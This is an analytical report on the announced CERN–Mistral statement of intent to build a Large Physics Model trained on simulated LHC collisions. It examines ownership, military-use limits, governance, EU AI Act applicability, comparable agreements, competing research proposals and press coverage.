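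CERN cannot provide this return alone, because its principles rule out a commercial role and competition with industry. If a training method could shorten the time it takes to design a car or turbine, a company would have to turn it into a product. Physicists would lose nothing, since they could still use the method for free. They would also gain a partner with engineers and experience that CERN lacks, which Mistral may be unwilling to provide for prestige alone.

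The objection is that the public would take much of the risk while private investors took the profit. Member states have paid for decades of work on detectors and simulation software, and Mistral could build on it without buying a licence. If the resulting product succeeded, manufacturers in those states would have to pay Mistral for it. France and Austria, where Mistral has offices, would get more of the jobs than most other member states. CERN's AI strategy calls for "balanced industrial participation", which is difficult to achieve with a single company.

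Emmi's history can support either side. Its models came partly from Johannes Kepler University Linz, a public university, and Mistral bought the company about a year and a half after it was spun out. Austria gained a company and then a Mistral office, but control passed to a French firm.

The fairness of the deal would depend mostly on what Mistral contributed and whether others could use the results. If Mistral paid for the computing and the partners published the methods, its advantage would be a head start and some experienced engineers, which seems modest. If CERN paid a large share and Mistral kept the methods secret, the arrangement would look much more like a subsidy. Nobody outside the partnership knows which case is closer to the plan.

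Some people might object to Mistral as a partner however generous the contract, because the project would strengthen a defence supplier. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), which includes a chapter on CERN by the physicist John Ellis, argues for rules that keep civilian research apart from military work. CERN could answer that many of Europe's large engineering companies have defence customers, and that refusing to work with them would leave it with few industrial partners.

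Publication would help with the first objection by letting Mistral's competitors use the methods, but would make the second worse by letting any arms manufacturer use them too. A confidential contract could restrict military use but would leave Mistral with the commercial advantage. The 2020 policy puts dissemination before revenue but does not rank dissemination against the military ban. For software, CERN has in practice accepted the risk of military use, since it recommends open source in most cases while admitting that it then cannot control such use.

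## Who decides on the partnership and oversees it

Only a contract can settle most of the questions about ownership and military use, and CERN and Mistral do not appear to have signed one. They have a statement of intent, which probably commits neither to much.

### What the statement of intent commits them to

The legal force of a statement of intent depends on its wording, not its title. A mostly non-binding text can still contain binding clauses, typically on confidentiality or on not negotiating with anyone else for a while. The partners have not published theirs, so outsiders cannot rule out such clauses.

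A recent CERN precedent suggests that the partnership document may be non-binding. In April 2024 CERN and the US government released a statement of intent on large research facilities, advanced computing and open science. *Statement of intent covers large infrastructure, advanced computing and open science*, published by Research Professional News, described it as non-binding. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's Director-General, signed it with Deirdre Mulligan, the US government's principal deputy chief technology officer.

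CERN has not named the people who signed with Mistral. Its October release quotes Porcari and Brandstetter but does not identify either as a signatory. CERN also does not mention a steering committee, a project leader or a procedure for disputes.

The partners will probably need a more formal agreement than the statement as soon as engineers start work. Knowledge Transfer Ireland's *KTI Practical Guide to Collaborative Research Agreements* suggests a letter of intent or a memorandum for exploratory research in which a company contributes a problem and some ideas, but no money, staff time or intellectual property. Mistral would contribute at least staff and know-how. Under the 2020 intellectual property policy, CERN also needs a formal written agreement before it transfers technology to other fields or into commercial use.

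The usual next step for joint research is a collaboration agreement. In a presentation on doing business with the laboratory, CERN (2024) said its collaborations with universities and research centres are "NOT commercial contracts". They run for several years, and the partner invests its own staff and material in a technology that both sides want. CERN isn't buying anything, so it doesn't have to hold a tender.

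A non-binding text can still matter at CERN, because the LHC experiments depend on several. In the General Conditions for all experiments on its site, CERN (2008) states that an experiment's memorandum of understanding is not legally binding, but that success depends on the parties keeping to it. Those memoranda have safeguards that the October statement seems to lack. The General Conditions are binding, and a board of the funding agencies can step in if an institute defaults. In the CMS memorandum on operating costs, CERN (2002) also asks funding agencies to give at least 18 months' notice before withdrawing.

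### Who can approve what at CERN

The member states have the final say at CERN through the Council. Gröniger-Voss (2007) showed, in slides on CERN's decision-making and legal status, that two committees advise the Council, one on science and one on finance, and that the Director-General is below it. Mark Thomson has been Director-General since January 2026. The bodies that deal with AI are newer and lower in the hierarchy.

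| Body | Role | Likely part in this project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | member states decide policy and budget | indirect, through the budget |
| Finance Committee | member states review spending | approves an R&D agreement if CERN pays in more than 200,000 francs |
| Director-General | runs CERN and represents it legally | signs the contract or delegates the signature |
| Chief Information Officer (CIO) | carries out the AI strategy | leads for CERN |
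| C4 board | heads of department, with the CIO in the chair | coordinates and sets priorities |
| AI Technical Committee | coordinates AI work | technical and risk advice |
| Research Board | approves experiments and substantial changes to them | none, unless an experiment changes substantially |

In its AI strategy, CERN assigns coordination, prioritisation, risk assessment and knowledge sharing jointly to the AI Technical Committee and the board of the CIO Community for Collaboration and Coordination (C4). The strategy does not divide these tasks between the two bodies or explicitly give either the power to stop a project.

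This leaves a lot of responsibility with the CIO's office. Its staff look for outside partners, and the CIO steers the AI strategy and chairs the board that would coordinate the resulting work. That may be efficient, but an independent check has to come from higher up or from the experiments. CERN's management can provide one, since it reviews the strategy's progress and risks and settles conflicts between priorities.

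The member states might not vote on the contract. Under the June 2026 procedure, the Finance Committee must approve an agreement only if it involves "a CERN financial contribution", and CERN does not specify whether staff time counts. If Mistral paid for the processors while CERN supplied physicists and simulated collisions, the agreement might not go to the committee. The Council would still influence the project through the budget, because CERN's AI planners had requested funding in the medium-term plan, which the Council approves.

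Two other bodies could take part. Pierini expected CERN to create an AI Program Group to connect the CIO and the management with AI work in the research and accelerator sectors. CERN has also proposed an Open Science Steering Board, with members from several departments, to manage how it carries out its open science policy. That board would be a sensible body to decide whether the policy covers model weights.

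### Freedom in a framework

CERN calls its way of governing AI "freedom in a framework". The management sets common priorities, pays for shared infrastructure and chooses partnerships. Departments, experiments and services keep responsibility for their scientific direction and for how they use AI. Central bodies do not prescribe research directions or particular technologies.

Under this arrangement, the CIO could have the Large Physics Model built but could not order ATLAS to use it to reconstruct collisions. ATLAS and the other three experiments would each test the model and decide whether to use it. They could decline if it was worse than the existing software or if nobody could explain its errors. If all four declined, CERN would have paid for a model that nobody used. CERN accepts that risk in principle, as its strategy encourages "high-risk, high-reward" work and tolerates failures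 that do not harm safety or scientific integrity.

The experiments may have less freedom in practice, because CERN's priorities affect what it funds. CERN says that shared infrastructure and capabilities will take precedence over "isolated or duplicative solutions", and that it expects AI to replace or retire some existing approaches. If CMS wanted to develop its own foundation model while CERN was building one with Mistral, nobody could forbid it, but CMS physicists might find it hard to get CERN's money or processors for a project that looked like a duplicate.

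Physicists have proposed a stronger form of outside review. According to Pierini's slides, EuCAIF, a European network for AI in fundamental physics, wants international AI collaborations organised like those that develop detectors. A new committee would review them much as the LHC Experiments Committee reviews the LHC experiments. The experiments would keep a strong presence in the collaborations so that they could adopt the results once mature. CERN has not said whether the work with Mistral would go through any such review.

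### What CERN can promise on the experiments' behalf

CERN hosts the LHC experiments and is a member of their collaborations, but it does not speak for them. Under the General Conditions, each collaboration appoints its own spokesperson and is free to organise itself as it likes, as long as it follows those conditions and its memorandum.

Under Article 7.3, CERN and each member institute may use data and knowledge from an experiment for their "own scientific non-military purposes". CERN could argue that training a reconstruction model is such a purpose and that Mistral is only helping. This argument is reasonable if CERN's staff train the model on CERN's computers with advice from Mistral. It is weaker once Mistral receives the files, because the article gives the company no rights and Mistral's purposes are partly commercial.

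A further obstacle to using official simulations is that some of the software and designs institutes contribute to an experiment are proprietary. Under Article 7.5, the other institutes receive a free licence to use this material "in the execution of the Experiment". If a simulation depends on it, CERN might therefore need the contributing institute's permission to use the simulation to build a general model with a company. The collaborations' own access rules would also apply.

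CERN has even less control over people's time. Visiting physicists must follow CERN's rules while on site, but their home institutes employ and pay them. CERN can assign its own staff to the Mistral project, but not a calorimeter expert from a university in Ohio. Knowledge of an experiment's detector is spread across hundreds of such people.

If a collaboration and CERN disagreed over any of this, either could take the dispute to the President of the CERN Council, whose decision would be final. The same procedure covers disputes within a collaboration, but disputes involving Mistral would need a separate one.

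CERN's management can probably commit CERN's money, staff, computers and any collisions it simulates in an invented detector. It would be safer for management to ask an experiment's collaboration before committing its unreleased data or its members' work. CERN may already have asked privately.

### Why Mistral

The AI strategy favors partnerships that strengthen the member states' competitiveness and sovereignty, which gives CERN a political reason to choose a European company. Sovereignty here roughly means the ability to build and run important technology without depending on others. In line with this, the October release calls Mistral "a leading European AI company" and presents the partnership as strengthening Europe.

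Two years earlier, *Phase VIII Strategy (2024-2026)* (Girone, 2024) set out the plans for openlab, CERN's industry programme. One aim was to train a common foundation model for uses at CERN. Openlab's established partner for this was the Simons Foundation, an American charity, and it was also interested in IBM, Meta and Oracle. For generative AI, openlab was talking to Nvidia and was interested in Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Untether AI, a Canadian chip company. The strategy did not list Mistral for either purpose.

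Openlab had also worked with an American supplier on this kind of model. Oracle's *CERN openlab uses OCI for AI model training in its research* (2024) describes using Oracle's cloud to test whether a model trained on one scientific analysis task could be applied to others.

It is not clear how CERN moved from that list to Mistral. CERN does not seem to have published a call for a partner to build a Large Physics Model. The only visible earlier contact is Thomas's product talk in October 2025, which is weak evidence that the two were even negotiating.

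The lack of a call would not necessarily break any rule, since the June procedure may not apply to Mistral. If it did, CERN would have to consider the partner's technical competence, willingness to share costs and risks, ability to deliver on time, and potential for a long relationship. CERN would also have to consider the partner's country, but the stated aim of that criterion is a global network of collaborators, which is almost the opposite of sovereignty.

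The case for a European partner is still fairly strong. Export rules or a dispute between governments can affect whether an American company can supply its customers, and CERN needs software that will work for decades. If Mistral releases the weights, CERN can keep running the model whatever happens to the company. A project like this might also help keep AI researchers in Europe. Europe offered few alternatives to Mistral.

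Choosing Mistral to avoid depending on American companies could leave CERN dependent on Mistral. The HL-LHC is due to run into the 2040s, and by then Mistral may have new owners, different licences or no interest in physics. Untether AI, which was on openlab's 2024 list, stopped supporting its products in 2025 after AMD hired its engineers. CERN says it will consider long-term maintainability and total cost of ownership when it ranks AI projects, and a model that only its developer can retrain would do badly on both.

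A more basic objection concerns CERN's independence. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists features that a European association of AI laboratories credits for CERN's success, including that industry has no direct control over it and that only public money funds it. A partnership would not give Mistral a vote at CERN. But if the experiments came to rely on a model that Mistral's engineers understood better than CERN's did, the company would have some influence over what the experiments could do and when.

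"European" is also an awkward label for the work. CERN's member states include Israel, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU. American, Japanese and Chinese institutes helped build the detectors and the software that simulates them. These institutes might accept a European company training the model, but they would have good reason to object if the terms favoured European users.

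### CERN is outside EU law and Mistral is inside it

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation under public international law rather than the law of any one country. CERN notes in the introduction to its standard contract terms that this status gives it privileges and immunities in its member states. National courts therefore cannot normally hear a case against CERN unless it agrees.

CERN also states in the AI strategy that it is not subject to EU policy or regulation, though it takes EU priorities into account. For example, it processes personal data solely under its own internal rules, which build on principles from its member states and the EU. It could similarly write AI rules that resemble the EU's AI Act without being bound by the Act.

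Mistral is a French company and has no such status. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation for the regulators
- give other developers the information they need to build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models above a certain scale must also assess and reduce serious risks. Mistral already has to deal with these rules for its language models.

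Most of them would probably not apply to the Large Physics Model. The Act exempts models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model also counts as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, only if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, images or video. A model of GPT-3's size could easily exceed that training threshold, since GPT-3 itself took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, but a model that reconstructs particles from detector signals would not generate language, images or video.

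The legal position could change if Mistral adapted the model for industrial customers, because the research exemption in the EU AI Act would no longer apply. The Act treats whoever puts a model on the market under their own name as its provider, even if the model is free. A regulator would therefore know to ask Mistral for documents if Mistral released the model, but might be unable to compel anyone to provide them if CERN did.

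### How comparable agreements work

CERN's published arrangements with other partners show what it usually asks for. Openlab has worked with companies since 2001, and the CERN-hosted Open Quantum Institute develops uses of quantum computers for public benefit. CERN's *Open Quantum Institute Framework Agreement*, a template for public and private partners, names Porcari, then head of the IT department, as CERN's representative, so she has experience with such contracts.

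| | CERN openlab | Open Quantum Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | framework agreement, then project agreements | the same |
| Partner's contribution | 30,000 francs a year, plus at least 300,000 in staff and in kind for full partners | each side pays its own costs unless they agree otherwise |
| Oversight | annual Collaboration Board, for full partners only | a named expert from each side and regular meetings |
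| Owner of the results | negotiated for each project | whoever created them; joint if the work was joint |
| Length | three-year phases; projects of one to three years | while CERN hosts the institute; either side can leave with three months' notice |

CERN openlab still lists these fees for the current phase, which ends this month. Companies that contribute less than 300,000 francs can join as associates, without a board seat. The board does little supervision. Girone describes an annual meeting to "review and celebrate" the projects' progress, held alongside a technical workshop. That may be enough for a small test of new processors, but a model that several experiments might use for their measurements needs closer oversight.

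Openlab's usual approach to ownership could suit CERN well. Its then head told Murphy in 2015 that CERN usually let a company own results that worked only inside that company's product, such as a small plug-in, but tended to keep stand-alone technology and license it separately. Under that practice, CERN would own a collider model that ran without Mistral's private software, and Mistral would own improvements to its training software.

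The programme has also tended to be open. Jones (2013), in *Governance*, listed openlab information as public unless explicitly marked otherwise. The British government's model contract for research with industry, *Collaboration Agreement* (2018), is more closed by default because it treats results that a party owns as that party's confidential information.

A detailed contract can come months after a framework agreement. Law Insider's *CERN openlab VI Project Agreement* (2019) lists a project contract from July 2019 under a framework the parties had signed in November 2018. That eight-month gap suggests that the lack of a full agreement with Mistral after seven weeks means very little.

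American national laboratories work under more detailed public rules. Federal law lets them sign cooperative research agreements in which they can supply a company with staff and equipment but not money. The government keeps a free licence to the resulting inventions, and the parties can hold back commercially valuable results for up to five years. Laboratories must give preference to companies that will manufacture in the United States. In November 2025, the executive order that created the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science, also required the Department of Energy to develop standard agreements for data use and model sharing, with clear policies on ownership and licensing. CERN does not seem to have published an equivalent for AI companies.

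### What a full agreement would need

The Open Quantum Institute template would be a decent first draft. It already calls for open publication as far as possible, rules out any implied endorsement by CERN and keeps joint projects separate from CERN's purchasing. Disputes go to three arbitrators in Geneva, which gets around CERN's immunity, and both sides must continue working in the meantime. For a model on which experiments might depend for decades, though, the partners would have to add or change several clauses:

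1. The contract should list the datasets that Mistral may use, where it may keep them and when it must delete them. For anything that belongs to an experiment, the collaboration should sign too, or at least give written consent.
2. CERN needs a permanent right to use the model for its whole scientific programme. The template gives each side a permanent licence to the other's results, but only "for the execution of a Project", so CERN's right to use a model that Mistral owned could be in doubt once the project ended.
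3. A steering committee should include people from the experiments and a chair from outside the CIO's office. It should have the power to stop the work if the model fails tests that the partners agreed on beforehand.
4. The partners should fix a date for releasing each part of the model, and name the person who can approve a delay. "Insofar as possible", the template's wording on publication, would let either side put it off indefinitely.
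5. The ban on military use should say whether it binds Mistral's own results. In the template it covers only CERN's technology and results.
6. Three months' notice is too short for software that an experiment uses every day. Mistral should have to hand over the weights, the training code and enough documentation for CERN to retrain the model, whether it leaves the project, is sold or goes bankrupt.
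7. The budget should show what each side pays, including staff time and processors, so that the Finance Committee can judge the full cost even if CERN's cash contribution is small.
8. Both sides should agree in advance to publish the contract, with prices removed if necessary. Under the template, neither partner may issue a press release or report about a project without the other's written approval, so without this clause Mistral could prevent CERN from explaining the terms to the physicists who would use the model.

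## How research institutions, AI companies and the press responded

Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for subatomic physics, responded on 16 October 2026, the day after the announcement. Its physicists work on ATLAS, ALICE and LHCb, so they might one day use the model. Nikhef's news article, *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, is friendly but does not formally endorse the partnership. It reports that the two partners sealed a strategic partnership and announced it at the International AI Summit in Dublin, but leaves out that they had signed only a statement of intent.

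Most of the opinion in the article comes from Sascha Caron, a physicist at Nikhef and Radboud University who gave a keynote at the summit. He said that AI could automate the whole chain of analysis in a single process, and argued that Europe must invest quickly and heavily in its own AI infrastructure to stay at the forefront of science.

Caron also stressed the urgent need for a first Large Physics Model "of our own" (a rough translation from the Dutch). The phrase could mean a European model, which a French company could help supply, or one that physicists control themselves, which would depend on the contract. Nikhef did not report what he thought of Mistral as a partner.

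Caron knows the subject well but has a stake in it, because more European spending would help his own field, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He coordinates physics for SCIANCE, a project that helps to set priorities for RAISE, a European initiative on AI in science. In *AI in physics*, a set of slides from before the deal, he put the part of RAISE most relevant to physicists at about €100 million a year. He also pointed out that the Netherlands had no national programme for AI in science, so physicists there had to compete for general research or AI grants.

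Nikhef ended its article by announcing that it would soon introduce "the Mistral system" in-house. The Large Physics Model does not exist yet, so this is probably one of Mistral's language-model products, though Nikhef did not say which. Nikhef may soon be a Mistral customer, which is relevant when reading its account of the deal.

### Measurements or simulations

Nikhef's description of a Large Physics Model is quite different from CERN's:

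| | CERN, 15 October | Nikhef, 16 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training material | billions of simulated proton-proton collisions | measurements, analyses, publications and theory |
| Main task | reconstructing collisions and identifying particles | helping to answer questions about physics |
| Comparison | today's chain of reconstruction algorithms | ChatGPT and other language models |

Nikhef was probably describing Large Physics Models in general rather than the planned model. It wrote about them in the plural and said what they "would" be fed with, and its list of inputs closely matches a proposal that Caron had helped write. Readers could easily miss this because the description comes just after a sentence that calls such a model the core of the agreement. If Nikhef were describing the planned model, Mistral would need recorded data, and the experiment collaborations would have to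 agree to provide it.

Nikhef did not claim inside knowledge of the training plans, so its article is weak evidence that Mistral will receive measurements. CERN's account of the data is more reliable.

### What physicists proposed in 2025

Caron and the philosopher of science Kristian Barman led the proposal, *Large Physics Models*, with 20 co-authors from physics, computer science and philosophy. It grew out of a workshop in Leiden in early 2024. They posted it in January 2025, and the *European Physical Journal C* published it later that year. The proposal is about AI in physics generally, and they wrote it long before the Mistral deal.

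Barman and colleagues want a network of models. A conversational model would learn from physics papers, textbooks and problems. Software would pass each request to a suitable specialised model, such as one for LHC collisions or gravitational waves. A physicist could ask, for example, whether a hypothetical particle was still compatible with LHC results. The system might find the relevant papers, simulate the particle, compare the simulation with recorded collisions and explain the result.

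CERN and Mistral plan to build something like the collider part of this network. Barman and colleagues assigned collision reconstruction, among other tasks, to a specialised particle-physics model. They also suggested pretraining on raw experimental data, including sequences of LHC particles, which goes beyond the simulated collisions that CERN has announced.

Barman and colleagues considered leaving model development to companies, which have more money, computing power and AI specialists. Using commercial models would also let physicists spend their time on physics. But the group preferred that physicists lead the development. Physicists who control the training data, design and tests can check that the model meets scientific standards such as reproducibility and peer review, and can keep it available after a company loses interest.

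They wanted to organise the work like an experiment collaboration, to pool computing and expertise that no single group has. It would have three communities:

- Developers would prepare the data and build the models.
- Evaluators would test the models, including on data unlike the training data, and keep some test questions unpublished so that nobody could train on them.
- Philosophers of science would study what it means for a model to understand physics, and how its use changes research.

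### A collaboration or a single company

A partnership with Mistral is compatible with this proposal. Barman and colleagues advised physicists to "actively seek out strategic collaborations with industry partners", provided that physicists kept the leading role, and named CERN as a possible source of support.

It is hard to judge whether the October plan meets that condition. CERN employs many physicists and could insist on choosing the simulations and the tests, but neither university physicists nor the experiments have an announced role. Outside institutes would help decide what the model should do in a collaboration like ATLAS, whereas in a partnership between CERN and one company they may only be able to accept or reject the finished product.

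The strongest argument for working with a single company is speed. Barman and colleagues worried that a physics model might be "dead on arrival" because industry moves faster than a scientific collaboration can. This risk seems greatest for their conversational model, which would compete with commercial language models that improve every few months. It seems smaller for a reconstruction model, since few companies would build one without a partner like CERN, so a slower project led by physicists would be less likely to produce a model that was already obsolete.

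Barman and colleagues also thought that physicists had a "natural moat" of advantages that companies could not easily copy: their knowledge of physics, their control over specialised data and their simulation software. Some of that software is already public, so the advantage lies partly in knowing how to use it. Mistral's engineers would learn some of this by working with CERN, so it gives physicists bargaining power mostly before the work begins.

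### The European research programme

EuCAIF, the European network for AI in fundamental physics, has a more concrete plan, with research groups modelled on those that develop detectors. In 2025 it submitted the plan to the group updating Europe's strategy for particle physics. The network has around 60 senior members, called fellows, and a rotating management board of five.

*AI-RDs*, a draft of the plan by Caron, Pierini and colleagues, gives eight examples of subjects for such groups, from controlling accelerators to theoretical calculations. The reconstruction group comes closest to the Mistral project, since it could eventually produce foundation models that process a whole collision from end to end. EuCAIF, CERN and the directors of large European laboratories would have members on the committee overseeing the groups.

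CERN would lead the implementation and provide processors, software and connections to Europe's supercomputing centres. Caron and colleagues also imagined a world centre for scientific AI at CERN that would strengthen partnerships with industry. They acknowledged that large physics models were beyond the resources of the groups then working on AI in particle physics.

The *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (2025), a wider survey by EuCAIF and its partner organisations, similarly reported that physicists lacked computing power and expertise and had difficulty turning research prototypes into software for everyday use. Mistral could help with all of these problems, especially if it supplied processors as well as engineers.

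Maurizio Pierini, now CERN's AI lead, was involved in both the Mistral deal and the EuCAIF proposal, as one of the proposal's main authors. In his 2026 slides from before the deal, he wrote that partnerships with outside organisations could "feed resources into the AI-RD scheme", his name for the EuCAIF plan. He evidently saw such partnerships as compatible with the plan. In the best case for other physicists, Mistral would pay for some of the computing and a EuCAIF group would help design and test the model. CERN has not announced any such arrangement.

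### The American plan

American particle physicists published their own plan eight months before the deal. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026) called for a national collaboration of government laboratories, universities and industry partners, with a core equivalent to at least 120 full-time staff. Wuchterl's 2025 proposal for a Large Physics Model at CERN had asked for five people, though the American plan covers far more than one model.

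The plan draws on more than 100 contributions from about 150 people at 50 institutions. Aarrestad and colleagues want AI to assist at every stage of an experiment, from designing the detector to interpreting the results. One target is to cut the time needed to develop an analysis, now typically several years, by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

For reconstruction, they want foundation models that start from raw sensor data, as CERN apparently does. They would pretrain these models on simulation and on current and archived experimental data, so they would need recorded collisions from the start. They also expect HL-LHC experiments to need trillions of simulated events, compared with CERN's "billions".

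Aarrestad and colleagues reported that conventional algorithms still beat specialised neural networks at some reconstruction tasks, such as parts of tracking and clustering. They thought improving on these algorithms would probably take larger models or better AI methods. This supports bringing in a company that trains large models, but it also means existing software will be hard for the Large Physics Model to beat.

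Aarrestad and colleagues rejected the usual arrangement in which each institute brings its own budget, because it would not sustain work on this scale. Instead, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and private foundations would fund and manage a common core. Each year the collaboration would adjust each institute's funding according to its progress. The American operations programmes for the LHC already work in a similar way, each with about $40 million a year from two government funders. Aarrestad and colleagues did not present a full proposal, and wrote partly to inform funding agencies in case new money became available.

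| | Leadership | Role of companies | Resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Large Physics Models* | physicists, working with computer scientists and philosophers | provide computing and expertise | grants, philanthropy, industry and large laboratories |
| Caron and colleagues | research groups under a joint committee, with CERN leading implementation | partners of a possible centre at CERN | long-term funding; no sum given |
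| Aarrestad and colleagues | national laboratories and universities together | provide current AI technology and help to design systems | at least 120 full-time staff; government and private funders |
| CERN and Mistral | not announced | Mistral is one of the two partners | not announced |

All three proposals are open to companies, but none gives a single company half of the partnership. They also divide decisions among many institutes, which would make them slower to start and less dependent on any one member.

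The American and European plans rest on similar arguments about national strength. Aarrestad and colleagues want the United States to lead the world in AI for particle physics, while Caron wants Europe to have its own infrastructure. Yet American and European physicists work on many of the same detectors. The American part of CMS alone includes 51 universities and two national laboratories, whose physicists would be among the users of any model that CMS adopted. Two separate projects might waste money, but physicists could check two independently trained models against each other.

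### How news reports described the data

Most of the news reports repeated CERN's description of the training data correctly:

| Report | Training data | The exabyte of LHC data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters, 15 October | billions of simulated collisions | not mentioned |
| EconoTimes, 15 October | computer-simulated collisions, separate from LHC records | not mentioned |
| Lausson, headline and social-media text, 16 October | billions of simulations | data for the model to process |
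| Rochefort, headline and social-media text, 16 October | LHC collisions, without "simulated" | not mentioned |
| NEWSru.co.il, 18 October | billions of simulated collisions | an illustration of the scale of the task |
| Inside IT, 19 October | billions of simulated collisions | described under its own heading |

The clearest error is in the social-media line promoting Rochefort's article on the French technology site Clubic. Like the headline, it left out the word "simulated", and it described a model trained on "billions of LHC collisions" (translated). Anyone who read only that line would assume that Mistral was getting recorded data.

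CERN's wording made it easy to mistake the simulations for real collisions. CERN wrote that the model would train on "simulated proton-proton collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider". The phrase is confusing because simulated collisions take place in a computer, not at the collider, and dropping the word "simulated" leaves a description of real collisions. "Simulations of LHC collisions" would have been clearer.

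The social-media text for Lausson's article on the French site Numerama is misleading in a different way. It describes the million terabytes as data the model would process, which is not the same as training on them. CERN did not say it would run the finished model on the whole archive.

EconoTimes was the most careful. It distinguished the simulations from CERN's recorded data and also pointed out that the partners had not reported any results on how well the model works.

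The coverage gives little idea of what other physicists think. Reuters, EconoTimes, NEWSru.co.il and Inside IT relied on CERN and Mistral and quoted no independent scientist. Duncombe's later interview with Pierini added technical detail, but Pierini works for CERN.

### Who has not commented

General news and web searches about the partnership found no public statements from ALICE, ATLAS, CMS, LHCb, open-science organisations or rival AI companies. Nikhef is the only outside laboratory whose own account appears in the results. Such searches can miss newsletters, talks and social-media posts, and searching for each organisation separately might find more.

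Inist, a unit of the French national research organisation CNRS, runs a news-monitoring service for scientific information called LaLIST, which posted an item about the deal on 22 October. The item, *Le CERN et Mistral unissent leurs forces pour faire progresser l’IA* (2026), has the same title as CERN's release in French translation, and its summary repeats the release's sentence about combining CERN's expertise with Mistral's. LaLIST was passing on news, so the post does not show that CNRS supports the partnership.

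The experiment collaborations' silence doesn't reveal their position either. They may support the project, have objections they prefer to raise privately, or be waiting for a detailed plan. CERN may also not have asked them yet.
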